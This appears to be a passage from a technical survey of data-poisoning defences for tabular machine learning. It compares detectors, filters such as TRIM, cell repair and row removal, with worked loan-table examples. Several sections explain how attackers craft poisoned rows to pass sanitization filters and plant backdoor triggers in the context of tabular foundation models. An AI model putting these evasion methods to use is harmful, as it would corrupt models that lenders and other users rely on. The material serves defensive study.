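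Picket measures how badly the network reconstructs each cell and adds up these losses for the row:

Loss(*x*) = Σ Loss_i(*x*) / median(Loss_i),

where *x* is the row, *i* runs over the columns, and the median is taken over all the rows. Dividing by the median stops one column with large losses from dominating the score. Picket records the losses early in training, before the network has had time to memorise the errors, and removes rows with unusually high or unusually low scores.

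Liu and colleagues found that poisoned rows tend to be concentrated in a few places in the data, so the network learns them quickly and they get low scores. This is a reason to remove rows with low scores, even though the network predicts those rows best. Rows with accidental errors, by contrast, are internally inconsistent and have high losses.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of corruption in training data. Random noise swaps one category for another or adds a random amount to a number. Systematic noise adds a fixed amount to a number, or replaces a category in a way that depends on its old value and on another column. For adversarial noise, they used the Back-gradient attack to add poisoned rows. Only the adversarial noise is an attack, and its added rows, unlike the cells changed by the other two kinds, have no true values to restore. The experiments on training data therefore did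 not test an attacker who chooses which existing cells to falsify. Liu and colleagues did test an attack that alters existing values, but only in rows that an already trained model receives for prediction.

The results for poisoned rows were good. The table shows test accuracy with 20% of the training rows poisoned, on a wine quality dataset and on HTRU2, a dataset of signals from possible pulsars.

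| Table and model | Clean training data | Poisoned, nothing removed | Poisoned, after Picket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, logistic regression | 75.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| Wine, neural network | 72.0% | 65.6% | 71.3% |
| HTRU2, logistic regression | 94.4% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| HTRU2, neural network | 92.1% | 87.2% | 92.1% |

Picket recovered between 85% and 100% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Chosen errors were again much more harmful than random ones. Random noise of medium strength in 20% of the wine rows lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by less than two percentage points, while the attack lowered it by seven.

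However, the attack did not try to evade Picket. An attacker who knew that Picket removes rows with low losses could spread the poisoned rows out more, though they would probably do less damage. Picket was also much worse at finding some real errors. On the Food table, where 30% of rows have labelled real errors, Picket detected them with an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance, though these errors hardly affected the trained models.

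Another experiment supports the theory that relations between columns make errors easier to find. Liu and colleagues generated ten-column tables from varying numbers of hidden quantities, using the form *x* = *Az* that Liu and Rekatsinas studied in their work on corrupted cells. Picket detected errors better when the columns had more in common, but this made no difference to the three other detectors. Picket's network could also be used for repair, because it predicts a value for every cell hidden from it, but Liu and colleagues used the predictions only to score rows.

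Removing rows also disadvantaged minorities. On a household income survey with random noise, the share of clean rows that Picket kept was 37 percentage points lower for people in the language minority than for those in the majority.

The *Picket* paper states that most error detectors from database research are ineffective against adversarial corruption, and names Raha and a similar tool, HoloDetect, as examples. Liu and colleagues did not test this claim, as they compared Picket with three outlier detectors and ran neither Raha nor HoloDetect. They cite a 2018 paper by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang as support, but that paper is about defences that remove rows and appeared before Raha.

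Picket's results don't establish the claim, though it is plausible for false values that imitate clean ones. The results also partly contradict the same sentence's dismissal of outlier detectors. On the poisoned wine tables, Isolation Forest, a simple and widely used outlier detector, reached an AUC of 0.976 to 0.988, nearly as good as Picket's 0.978 to 0.992. It did poorly on HTRU2, where another simple detector worked well. The performance of these detectors depends on the table and the attack, and the same may be true of Raha.

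### Correcting in the direction of the manipulation

Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025) argue in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* that if a lender could tell that somebody had falsified a cell on purpose, it might also be able to correct the cell better. If an applicant has inflated their income, they argue, a cleaner should choose a plausible lower value that cancels the intended effect, rather than simply a frequent one. They acknowledge that Raha, which Abedjan helped develop along with Baran, takes no account of intent.

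The copied income in row 2 of the loan table shows what this could achieve. The true income was 31,000, but Baran would tend to keep the false 46,000. Suppose a person has flagged the cell and suspects that the attacker raised the income. A corrector that considers only lower values might choose 27,000, the income of the other borrower in the same postal area. The defaulters' average would then be 24,333, using the true incomes in rows 6 and 8. That is much closer to the true average of 25,667 than the 30,667 that the copied income gives.

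The method depends on knowing whether values were raised or lowered, which is harder for training data than for a loan application. Applicants nearly always gain by overstating their income. An attacker who poisons a training table might raise the incomes of borrowers who defaulted or lower the incomes of those who repaid, because both changes weaken the link between low income and default. If the lender suspects a correct income and lowers it, the change introduces a false value and may exaggerate that link.

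Abdelmaksoud and colleagues propose scoring each detected error from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be deliberate. The score would combine signals such as how much the column influences the model, whether a person would benefit from changing it, how rare the value is, and whether similar people have similar errors. They also sort columns by how easily users can manipulate them. Income and job title are easy to falsify because applicants often supply them without proof, while a credit score comes from other systems. An insider with write access to the lender's table could change any of these.

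Examples from the Adult dataset show that neither the size of a change nor its effect on a model's prediction is a reliable sign of intent. The researchers altered a few records and checked whether a trained model's predictions changed. Changing one man's occupation from protective services to tech support moved his prediction into the high-income class. Swapping two digits in another man's capital gains, from 2,635 to 6,235, had the same effect, though it looks like a typing mistake. A third record, with a false doctorate and a false country, got the same prediction as before.

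Some of the proposed signals also conflict. The swapped digits produce a value close to the true one, which counts as evidence of an accidental error, but this small change also alters the prediction, which counts as evidence of a deliberate one.

In another example, a third party discriminates against four married men from the Philippines. The attacker lowers the number that encodes their education to 5 but leaves the words "Bachelors" and "Masters" in the neighbouring column. Together with a change to one man's capital gains, this moves all four into the low-income class. Raha would have a good chance of noticing the false numbers, because the two education columns should determine each other and only the falsified rows break that rule in both directions. Baran could then work out the right number from the word. An attacker could avoid breaking the rule by changing both columns to match.

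The proposal has no experimental results yet, but Abdelmaksoud and colleagues plan to test it on four public tables, including German credit records. It starts from errors that the detector Raha has already found, so it can't help with falsified cells that Raha misses. The researchers expect that an attacker who knows the system and the data could imitate ordinary noise well enough to defeat most of their signals. They focus on how the model treats individuals and groups, and don't address attacks meant to damage the whole model.

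### Testing whether errors depend on the data

A simpler approach is to ask whether the errors occur at random. Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *MechDetect*, test this for one column at a time. They start with a list of which cells in the column are wrong, and train three sets of classifiers to predict that list:

- using all the columns;
- using all the columns, but with the list of errors shuffled;
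- using all the columns except the one with the errors.

Each set produces ten AUC scores from different splits of the data. If the scores with all columns are no higher than those for the shuffled list, MechDetect classifies the errors as random. If they are higher, it classifies the errors as dependent on the data and checks whether leaving out the column itself lowers the scores. If the scores fall, it classifies the errors as dependent on that column's own values. If they don't, it classifies them as dependent on the other columns. MechDetect uses the Mann-Whitney U test to determine whether each difference is large enough.

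Jung and colleagues inserted blanks into 101 tables, and MechDetect identified the right kind of dependence in 89% of cases on average. This result required the true values behind the blanks, which a defender doesn't have. When the classifiers saw only the damaged tables, the median accuracy for random blanks fell to about zero, because a blank reveals where the error is. Jung and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise with other kinds of error. But for falsified values, the lender would first need a detector to list the errors, and the researchers didn't test that case.

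A test of this kind could detect the patterns that Savage finds, since the worst ones depend on the blanked value and the outcome. The lender would have to include the outcome column, which Jung and colleagues left out of their experiments. Even then, the lender would struggle to conclude that an attack had occurred, because ordinary blanks also depend on the data. In the census tables that Zhu and colleagues examined, other columns predicted the blanks with high accuracy in 91% of cases, and presumably nobody had attacked those tables.

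An attacker could avoid the test by spreading errors at random, but an attack on the model as a whole would then probably do much less damage, since random corruption had little effect on Adult. The test would not protect the lender from a targeted attack. Jung and colleagues never used an error rate below 10%, and changing only one or a few rows leaves too few errors for a statistical test to find a pattern.

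## Experiments with removing suspicious rows

Security researchers have tested row removal against attackers much more often than anyone has tested cell repair, and some have built attacks to defeat row removal. In this literature, a filter scores each row by how suspicious it looks and deletes the highest-scoring rows before training. Most of the attacks in these experiments add whole rows, which have no original values for cell repair to restore.

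### How filters choose rows

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes five common filters for models that sort cases into classes, such as default and repayment. Each filter computes a score *s*(*x*, *y*) for a row with features *x* and outcome *y*. The defender sets a threshold so that the filter deletes a chosen share of each class.

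The simplest score is the distance from the class centre,

*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − μ_y‖,

where μ_y is the average row with outcome *y*. In the altered loan table, the three borrowers who defaulted have an average income of 96,667. Judged by income alone, the tenfold income in row 8 is 123,333 from this centre, so the filter deletes row 8 first. The next furthest is the clerk's true income of 24,000 in row 6. The copied 46,000 in row 2 is the closest of the three. If the lender deletes row 8 and recalculates, the centre falls to 35,000, and the true income and the copied one are both exactly 11,000 away from it.

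A variant called the slab filter measures deviation only along the line between the two class centres:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = |(μ_1 − μ_2) · (*x* − μ_y)|.

It ignores odd values in columns that do not help to separate the classes.

Other filters look at a row's neighbours. One deletes rows that are far from their *k*-th nearest neighbour, and Koh and colleagues set *k* to 5. Deep k-NN, which Han and colleagues included in their tests of SAGE, deletes an example if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. In the loan table, row 2 is the only one of the three LS6 borrowers who defaulted. If the other two are its neighbours, this rule deletes row 2. It would have done the same before the attack, when the nurse's income was still correct, so the rule may delete a borrower who is only unusual.

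A loss filter trains a model on the whole table, including any poisoned rows, and deletes the rows that the model fits worst. The last of the five filters uses singular value decomposition to find a few directions that account for most of the variation in the table. It deletes rows far from those directions, on the assumption that genuine rows follow the usual relations between columns.

### TRIM

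The loss filter has an obvious weakness, which is that the model judging the rows has already learned from the false ones. TRIM, the method that Jagielski and colleagues designed for regression, deals with this by refitting the model after each round of discarding. Suppose the table has *N* rows and the defender expects *p* of them to be poisoned. TRIM looks for the model *f* and the set *I* of *N* − *p* rows that together give the smallest error:

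minimise Σ (*f*(*x_i*) − *y_i*)² over *f* and *I*, where the sum runs over the rows *i* in *I*.

There are usually far too many sets to try them all, so TRIM works in a loop:

1. Choose *N* − *p* rows at random and fit a regression to them.
2. Compute the error of every row in the table, including the rows left out.
3. Keep the *N* − *p* rows with the smallest errors and fit the regression again.
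4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops falling.

Suppose a lender predicts interest rates from a risk grade between 1 and 6. The genuine rates rise by two percentage points per grade, and an attacker has added two rows that pair the worst grade with a rate of 2%. The defender sets the number of false rows in TRIM to two. TRIM first selects rows at random, leaving out rows 3 and 8.

| Row | Risk grade | Interest rate | Error after first fit (points) | Error after second fit (points) |
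|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 8% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 3.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 14% | 4.2 | 0 |
| 7 (false) | 6 | 2% | 7.8 | 12 |
| 8 (false) | 6 | 2% | 7.8 | 12 |

The first line is too flat because row 7 pulls it down, but the two false rows still have the largest errors. TRIM discards them, brings back row 3, and recovers the true relation.

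TRIM can keep the false rows if it starts from a different set. If it starts with rows 1 to 4 and both false rows, the fitted line slopes downwards, and the genuine rows 5 and 6 have the largest errors, at 7.5 and 10.1 points. TRIM discards those two and stops, because the next round would choose the same set. The lender could run TRIM from several random starts and keep the result with the smallest error, which is the correct one in this example. This helps only if the false rows fit badly with the genuine ones.

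Jagielski and colleagues report that in TRIM's first tests, its models had errors within 1% of those of models trained on unpoisoned data. Huber regression, an older method that gives outliers less weight, had an error 1,295 times TRIM's.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

The filters stopped all the existing poisoning attacks that Koh and colleagues tried. Those attacks placed false rows wherever they would do the most damage, which usually made the rows look abnormal. The researchers then designed three attacks to get past the filters. With these attacks, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error of a linear spam detector, trained on emails from the company Enron, from 3% to 24%. For a model that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

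These attackers know the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know this much, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should withstand this worst case.

Such attacks pass because a filter has to leave room for natural variation. Genuine rows vary in many directions, and much of that variation cancels out. An attacker can place all the false rows within the permitted range and on the side where they do the most harm. In formal terms, the attacker chooses the false rows to maximise the test error of the trained model, subject to

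*s*(*x*, *y*) < τ_y for every false row,

where τ_y is the filter's threshold for class *y*.

A small attack hardly moves the class centre or the threshold, so the attacker can predict both and choose rows that pass the filter. Suppose 1,000 borrowers who defaulted earn 25,000 on average and the filter accepts incomes within 15,000 of the centre. If an attacker adds 30 such borrowers earning 39,000 each, the average rises by only about 400, and all 30 stay within the limit.

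The nearest-neighbour filter is more sensitive to individual rows, but an attacker can defeat it by clustering false rows. With *k* set to 5, six identical false rows are enough, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. Clustering does not necessarily weaken the attack. For logistic regression and support vector machines (another type of classifier), Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker who can produce a model with scattered false rows can produce the same model with the same number of rows or fewer, placed at just two points, one for each class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points.

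To pass a loss filter, the attacker chooses a "decoy" model that fits the training data well but makes many errors on the test data. The attacker then adds rows that the decoy also fits well. If these rows pull the trained model close enough to the decoy, they have low losses and the filter keeps them. In the interest-rate example, TRIM's unlucky start similarly produced a model that fitted the false rows better than some genuine ones.

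Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors are well suited to errors that arise independently, but that a defence against poisoning must allow for coordinated rows. The attackers in their study write whole rows. An attacker who can change only one cell in each genuine row has less freedom, but the rest of the row is real, so the row probably starts well within the filter's limits.

### Stealthy attacks on regression

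An attacker may not need to know which filter the defender uses. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) attack an undefended model while also trying to make the false rows hard to detect. A weight α sets the balance between these aims, from damage alone at α = 1 to almost only stealth at α = 0.1. They tested the attacks on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances.

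They measured each defence by its gain,

gain = 100 × (*E*_0 − *E*_d) / *E*_0,

where *E*_0 is the model's test error without a defence and *E*_d its error with one. A negative gain means that the lender would have done better to leave the poisoned table alone.

Most of the defences had a negative gain against the stealthiest attacks. The defences included TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for rows with an unusual influence on the fit. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. Defences such as TRIM also need an estimate of how many rows are false, and a wrong estimate can make them delete more genuine rows.

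False rows caused less error in the undefended model when they had to look more ordinary, so a stealthy attacker needs more of them to do the same damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider a larger number of false rows realistic when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. A lender might face a similar risk if a single broker supplied a large share of its records.

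In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss false rows when they made up more than about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had told it how many there were. They think that above this share, the false rows pull the regression so far towards themselves that the genuine rows have errors as large or larger.

Their own defence, BayesClean, uses a regression that estimates how uncertain each prediction is. For a row *x*, the variance of the prediction is

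σ² = noise in the data + *x*ᵀΣ*x*,

where the matrix Σ describes the uncertainty about the regression's weights. BayesClean removes rows whose outcomes lie more than a set number of σ from the prediction. False rows that conflict with the rest of the data increase the estimated noise and so widen the accepted range. The defender therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how many rows to delete.

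BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most of them when more than 20% to 30% of the rows were false. However, the attacks in these tests did not target BayesClean. An attacker who knew its limits could presumably place rows just inside them, as Koh and colleagues did with the older filters.

### Filters designed for one attack

Filters can be extremely accurate when the defender knows which attack to expect. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, designed four filters against Beta Poisoning. This attack combines several genuine examples *x_i* of one class into a false example,

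*x_p* = Σ β_i *x_i*,

and labels it as the other class. The attacker chooses the weights β_i so that the result looks typical of the imitated class. The false examples therefore form a tight cluster near the centre of that class, under the wrong label.

The researchers tested the filters on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of planes and ships (CIFAR-10), with a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Rule for deleting an example | F1, MNIST | F1, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 |
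|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually close to its neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Most common label changes when the neighbourhood doubles | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| In the cluster nearest the other class's centre | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Within a set distance of the other class's centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first rule deletes crowded rows and keeps isolated ones, the reverse of the nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues defeated. The second rule flags many genuine examples near the boundary between the classes, because their wider neighbourhood contains more of the other class.

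These are best-case scores, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave each filter its highest accuracy. The first and last rules did worse when the distance threshold was too high or too low, and a defender who doesn't know which rows are false can't tune the threshold this way. The researchers did not test an attacker who tries to evade the filters, but they suggest doing so in future work.

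The first rule could also seriously damage tables, where genuine rows are often identical. In his study of tabular foundation models, Alparslan found a mammography table in which one case had 708 exact copies, all correctly labelled, among 2,400 rows. The rule averages the distance to the nearest 10% of examples, here 240 rows. That average is zero for each of the 708 copies, so the rule would delete them all, nearly 30% of the table.

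### Backdoors and poisoned context rows

Tabular foundation models read a set of labelled rows, called the context, each time they make a prediction. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in this context using two datasets of network traffic. They altered 10 of 2,000 rows by setting certain features to a trigger value and labelling the rows as harmless. When malicious traffic carried the same trigger, the models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL classified 96% to 100% of it as harmless. Accuracy on traffic without the trigger stayed above 99% when they altered more rows.

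Nassiri and colleagues tested no defence against these backdoors. Their main trigger sets a feature to 10 on a standardised scale, about ten standard deviations from its mean, so a distance-based filter and Raha's Gaussian checks should both detect it. They also tried smaller triggers that add as little as a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

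Backdoors also work in models trained on a table in the usual way. Nassiri and colleagues cite Pleiter and colleagues, who planted strong backdoors in transformers and in XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. One version of the attack changes only the features and leaves every label correct. Nassiri and colleagues also cite CatBack, an attack that targets tables with both numbers and categories.

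Another of their experiments gives some support to the idea behind filtering, that false rows must differ from genuine ones to do much harm. The attacker could choose which genuine rows went into the context but could not alter them. Filling up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. But the models were at least 99% accurate on both datasets to begin with, and the researchers tried only one way of choosing the rows.

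Alparslan tested a defence for the context against the attack that inserts exact copies of a target case under the wrong label. Before each prediction, the defence searches the context for exact duplicates of the new case. It has to run every time because any case could be the target. It found every false copy in the experiments, whether the attacker had inserted one or five. Without an attack, it flagged 2% of cases on average.

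That rate could be much higher in other tables. About 41% of the rows in one of the network datasets were exact duplicates, which Nassiri and colleagues removed before their experiments.

Alparslan treats an alarm as a reason to check the prediction, which is wiser than deleting every duplicate because genuine duplicates can protect a case. A single false copy never changed the prediction when the context also held a correctly labelled one. However, the check misses a false row that differs slightly from the target.

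Timing matters more here than in ordinary training. If the model reads its context from a table in daily use, an attacker can insert a false row just before a prediction and delete it afterwards. A lender that filtered its records once a night would miss that row. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the context used for each prediction and restricting who can write to its source.

### Learning from a few verified poisons

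Most of these filters don't need any rows that the defender knows to be poisoned. SAGE, by Han and colleagues, starts with a few examples that an expert has verified as poisoned and a few verified as clean. The researchers tested it on images. Their standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has two poisoned images and 20 clean ones, two from each of the ten classes.

SAGE first trains a neural network on a separate image collection, so that images of the same kind get similar lists of numbers. It then estimates the probability that an unverified image *i* is poisoned by comparing its list *z_i* with those of the verified images *j*:

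*ĝ_i* = Σ exp(τ · sim(*z_i*, *z_j*)) *g_j* / Σ exp(τ · sim(*z_i*, *z_j*)).

Here *g_j* is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, sim is the cosine similarity, and a higher τ gives more weight to the most similar images. SAGE deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5. SAGE can't overfit the 22 verified examples because it doesn't fit a model to them.

The table shows results for Gradient Matching, a targeted attack that slightly alters images but leaves their labels correct. In this test the attacker altered 500 of 50,000 training images. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and EPIC drops images whose effect on training is unlike that of other images.

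| Defence | Images deleted | Poisoned images among them | Attack success | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE and EPIC reduced the attack's success to the same level, but EPIC deleted 20,174 images, 22 times as many as SAGE. Only 60 of them were poisoned, whereas deleting the same number at random would have removed about 200 poisoned images. Han and colleagues argue that researchers should report how much data a defence deletes alongside the attack's success rate, since defences that reduce that rate equally can still differ in these ways.

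The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN deleted less than 0.5% of the images, yet the model's accuracy was almost five percentage points lower than without a defence. Losing so few images can hardly explain such a large drop.

SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image collection, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images and lowered one attack's success from 30% to 10%. Against four kinds of backdoor, it cut the success rate from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Another defence, FLARE, did better than SAGE against all four, but it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

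Collecting the small verified set may also take a lot of work. With 1% of the images poisoned, an expert checking images at random would need to inspect 200 on average to come across two poisoned ones. If the expert recognised only 14% of the poisoned images, like the annotators in the study that Han and colleagues cite, finding two would take about 1,400 inspections on average. SAGE is more practical when an investigation into an attack has already produced some confirmed examples.

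It also relies on the verified poisons resembling the rest. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, which would probably weaken their effect, but they did not test this. They also say that data other than images would need a separate evaluation. In the lender's table, rows with copied incomes may have nothing in common that sets them apart from genuine rows, so two confirmed cases might not help find a third.

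### Whose rows the filters delete

Filters can delete far more genuine rows from some groups than from others, as Picket did with the language minority in a household income survey.

Simple filters can have the same effect when a small group differs from the rest. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have repaid their loans. The 900 employees among them earn 30,000 on average and the 100 self-employed earn 45,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000 in each group. If the lender deletes the 50 borrowers whose incomes are furthest from the overall average, it will remove about 44% of the self-employed and less than 1% of the employees, even though every income is correct.

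Koh and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, so their filters delete the same share of borrowers who defaulted as of borrowers who repaid. This would not help the self-employed in the example, because all 1,000 borrowers belong to the same class.

Filters that use a model's errors may also delete too many rows with the rarer outcome if they apply one threshold to the whole table. In 13 of the tables that Alparslan used, one outcome was clearly less common than the other. Before any attack, TabICL correctly predicted 318 of 325 cases with the common outcome, but only 234 of 305 with the rarer one. A filter that deleted every case the model got wrong would lose 2% of the cases with the common outcome and 23% of those with the rarer one. These were new cases rather than training rows, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a loss filter would do.

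The choice of verified clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues picked SAGE's examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE deleted roughly ten times as many clean images. The classes in that test were kinds of object, but a lender could have a similar problem if its verified clean rows included no self-employed borrowers.

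## Repair and removal compared

A lender that has flagged suspicious cells must either repair them or delete their rows. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the results differ.

### A table with 1,000 falsified cells

The lender's training table has 10,000 rows and 20 columns. An attacker has falsified 1,000 of its 200,000 cells, each in a different row, which affects 0.5% of the cells but 10% of the rows. The lender's detector has a recall of 70% and a precision of 80%, so it finds 700 of the false cells and also flags 175 clean ones. We assume that the 875 flags are all in different rows, and that the 175 rows with false alarms contain no false cells.

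If the lender removes the flagged rows, 9,125 remain, and 300 of them contain a false cell that the detector missed. If it instead repairs the flagged cells with a corrector that restores 60% of the false ones, 420 cells regain their true values and 280 get new wrong values. The corrector may also introduce errors into some or all of the 175 clean cells that were wrongly flagged.

| | No action | Removal | Repair |
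|---|---|---|---|
| Rows left | 10,000 | 9,125 | 10,000 |
| Cells with the attacker's value | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Cells with a wrong repair | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Clean cells spoiled | 0 | 0 | up to 175 |
| True cells discarded | 0 | 16,800 | 0 |

Removal and repair both leave the 300 cells that the detector missed in place. They differ only in how they treat the 875 flagged cells, so a lender with a weak detector gains little from a better corrector.

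Removal also leaves fewer false cells than repair, unless the corrector makes no mistakes. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Rows after removal | False cells after removal | False cells after repair, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,125 | 300 | 755 |
| Recall of 90% | 8,875 | 100 | 685 |
| Precision of 20% | 6,500 | 300 | 3,380 |
| 95% of restorations correct | 9,125 | 300 | 510 |
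| Five false cells to a row | about 9,625 | about 2 | 755 |

Better recall helps removal more than repair, because the corrector gets 40% of the newly found cells wrong. With poor precision, removal deletes over a third of the lender's table, and repair could introduce 2,800 new errors into a table that had 1,000.

In the last line, the attacker has put the 1,000 false cells into only 200 rows, five to a row. If the detector has a 70% chance of catching each cell independently, it misses all five in about one row in 400, so removing the flagged rows gets rid of nearly all the false cells.

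### What a wrong repair still does

A count of false cells gives the same weight to a wrong repair as to the attacker's value. But the attacker chose that value to damage the model, while the cleaning tool's error may be small or in a different direction.

Suppose that all 1,000 false cells are in the income column and that the attacker raised each income by 20,000. Let ρ be the share of that increase that remains, on average, after a wrong repair. If ρ is 1, the wrong repairs are as misleading as the attack, and if it is 0, their errors cancel out. Assume also that the errors in the spoiled clean cells cancel out, and that the attacker chose rows without regard to income. The average income in the table is then too high by

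300 × 20,000 / 9,125 = 658 after removal, and

(300 + 280ρ) × 20,000 / 10,000 = 600 + 560ρ after repair.

Repair gives a more accurate average than removal only if ρ is below about 0.1. If wrong repairs kept the whole increase, the corrector would have to get about 96% of its repairs right to match removal.

The result changes when the attacker concentrates the errors in one group, as in Savage's most damaging error patterns. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 borrowers defaulted, all the false incomes belong to them, and the false alarms fall on borrowers who repaid. Removal leaves 800 defaulters, 300 of them with false incomes, and their average income is too high by 7,500. Repair keeps all 1,500, and their average is too high by 4,000 + 3,733ρ. Repair therefore does better when ρ is below about 0.94.

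The missed cells cause this reversal. They make up 300 of 800 defaulters after removal but only 300 of 1,500 after repair. Removal also lowers the table's default rate from 15% to 8.8%.

The size of ρ depends on the attack. In the small loan table, the attacker multiplied a clerk's income of 22,000 by ten, and Baran would probably have replaced the result with 38,000 or 24,000. Both are wrong, but they keep only 8% and 1% of the attacker's increase, respectively. For the nurse's copied income of 46,000, the best-supported correction was 46,000 again, so ρ would be 1. Repair can undo most of the harm from a crude change without finding the true value, but a false value that resembles its neighbours may remain even after the detector has flagged it.

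### Removal and correction of ordinary errors

*A Comparison of Noise Handling Techniques* (Teng, 2001) compares repair and removal directly, though only for random errors. Teng added errors to 12 public tables and trained decision trees on three versions of each: one with the errors left in, one with the rows that a first tree had misclassified deleted, and one with those rows corrected instead.

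Teng's correction method, called polishing, predicts each column from the others and from the outcome. Where a prediction differs from the recorded value, the prediction becomes a proposed replacement. The method then tests the proposals with ten classifiers, each trained on a different nine tenths of the data. It keeps a set of changes to a row only if all ten classifiers predict the outcome correctly from the changed row.

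The table shows accuracy on zoo, a small dataset of animals. At a noise level of 10%, each value has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random value, which may be the same as the original.

| Noise level | Rows with an error | No cleaning | Rows deleted | Rows corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 91.2% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 87% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| 30% | 98% | 77.4% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
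| 40% | 100% | 78.3% | 80.3% | 87.1% |

Correction clearly did better than deletion at every level except 20%, where the gaps were small compared with the variation between test runs. Across the 12 tables, wherever the methods differed significantly, correction did better than deletion and deletion did better than no cleaning, with two exceptions.

These conditions favour correction more than the lender's do. At the 10% noise level, nine of the 12 tables had errors in more than half of their rows. Teng points out that a perfect filter would have left very little to learn from. In the 10,000-row example, a perfect filter would still leave 9,000 rows.

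Polishing also relies on the recorded outcome, which an attacker may have changed. If the attacker has marked a borrower who repaid as a defaulter, polishing might replace that borrower's true income with a lower one because the lower figure makes it easier for the ten classifiers to predict the false outcome.

### Restoring poisoned examples

*PD-AutoR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neural network that detects and restores poisoned examples before anyone trains a model on them. The method is transductive, so the network trains on the same poisoned data it has to restore. The network is a transformer whose attention mechanism is meant to pick out the parts of an example that need restoring, even if the defender doesn't know how the attacker works.

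Chen and colleagues claim high accuracy in detection and restoration, based on a theoretical analysis and experiments that they call preliminary. Their abstract names no attack and reports no comparison with deletion, so it gives a lender no reason to prefer restoration. Training on the poisoned data could also lead the network to learn a consistent falsehood as the normal pattern, which is the problem that Baran has with false majorities.

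An older study did make the comparison, on images. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, start with a detector that picks out a reference set of images, most of them clean. Deletion means training on this set alone. Mendata keeps the remaining, untrusted images as well, but changes their pixels so that, as a group, they resemble the reference set. It looks for changes δ_j that

minimise *d*(altered images, reference images) + λ Σ‖δ_j‖²,

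where *d* is the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were heaps of earth. The second term limits the size of the changes.

In each round, the program trains a small network to tell the untrusted images from the reference images, then adjusts the untrusted images that look least like the reference set. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set λ to 0 and kept the changes small by stopping after at most 30 rounds. The program then doubles each change to make sure it disrupts the attack.

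The researchers poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a backdoor, leaving the labels correct. Without a defence, the trained model was 91.9% accurate and the backdoor worked 89.5% of the time. For the first three rows of the next table, they simulated the detector to control its quality. The last row uses a real detector based on nearest neighbours.

| Reference set | Accuracy, rest deleted | Accuracy, rest altered | Attack success, rest deleted | Attack success, rest altered |
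|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of clean images, no poison | 56.1% | 91.3% | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| 30% of clean images, 0.2% poison | 80.7% | 92.0% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 30% of clean images, 0.9% poison | 76.1% | 91.9% | 5.0% | 31.9% |
| 30,000 images, real detector | 84.2% | 89.6% | 4.3% | 5.0% |

Altering the images works much better than deleting 90% of the data, but the gap narrows as the detector keeps more. With the real detector's largest reference set, the model reached 89.0% after deletion and 90.8% with Mendata.

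The third line shows the danger of keeping every image. Its reference set contains almost the same share of poison as the whole collection, so the detector is hardly better than chance. Mendata then makes the untrusted images resemble this contaminated set, and all 500 poisoned images stay in the training data. Deletion works better against the backdoor because it removes 70% of all images, including about 365 of the poisoned ones.

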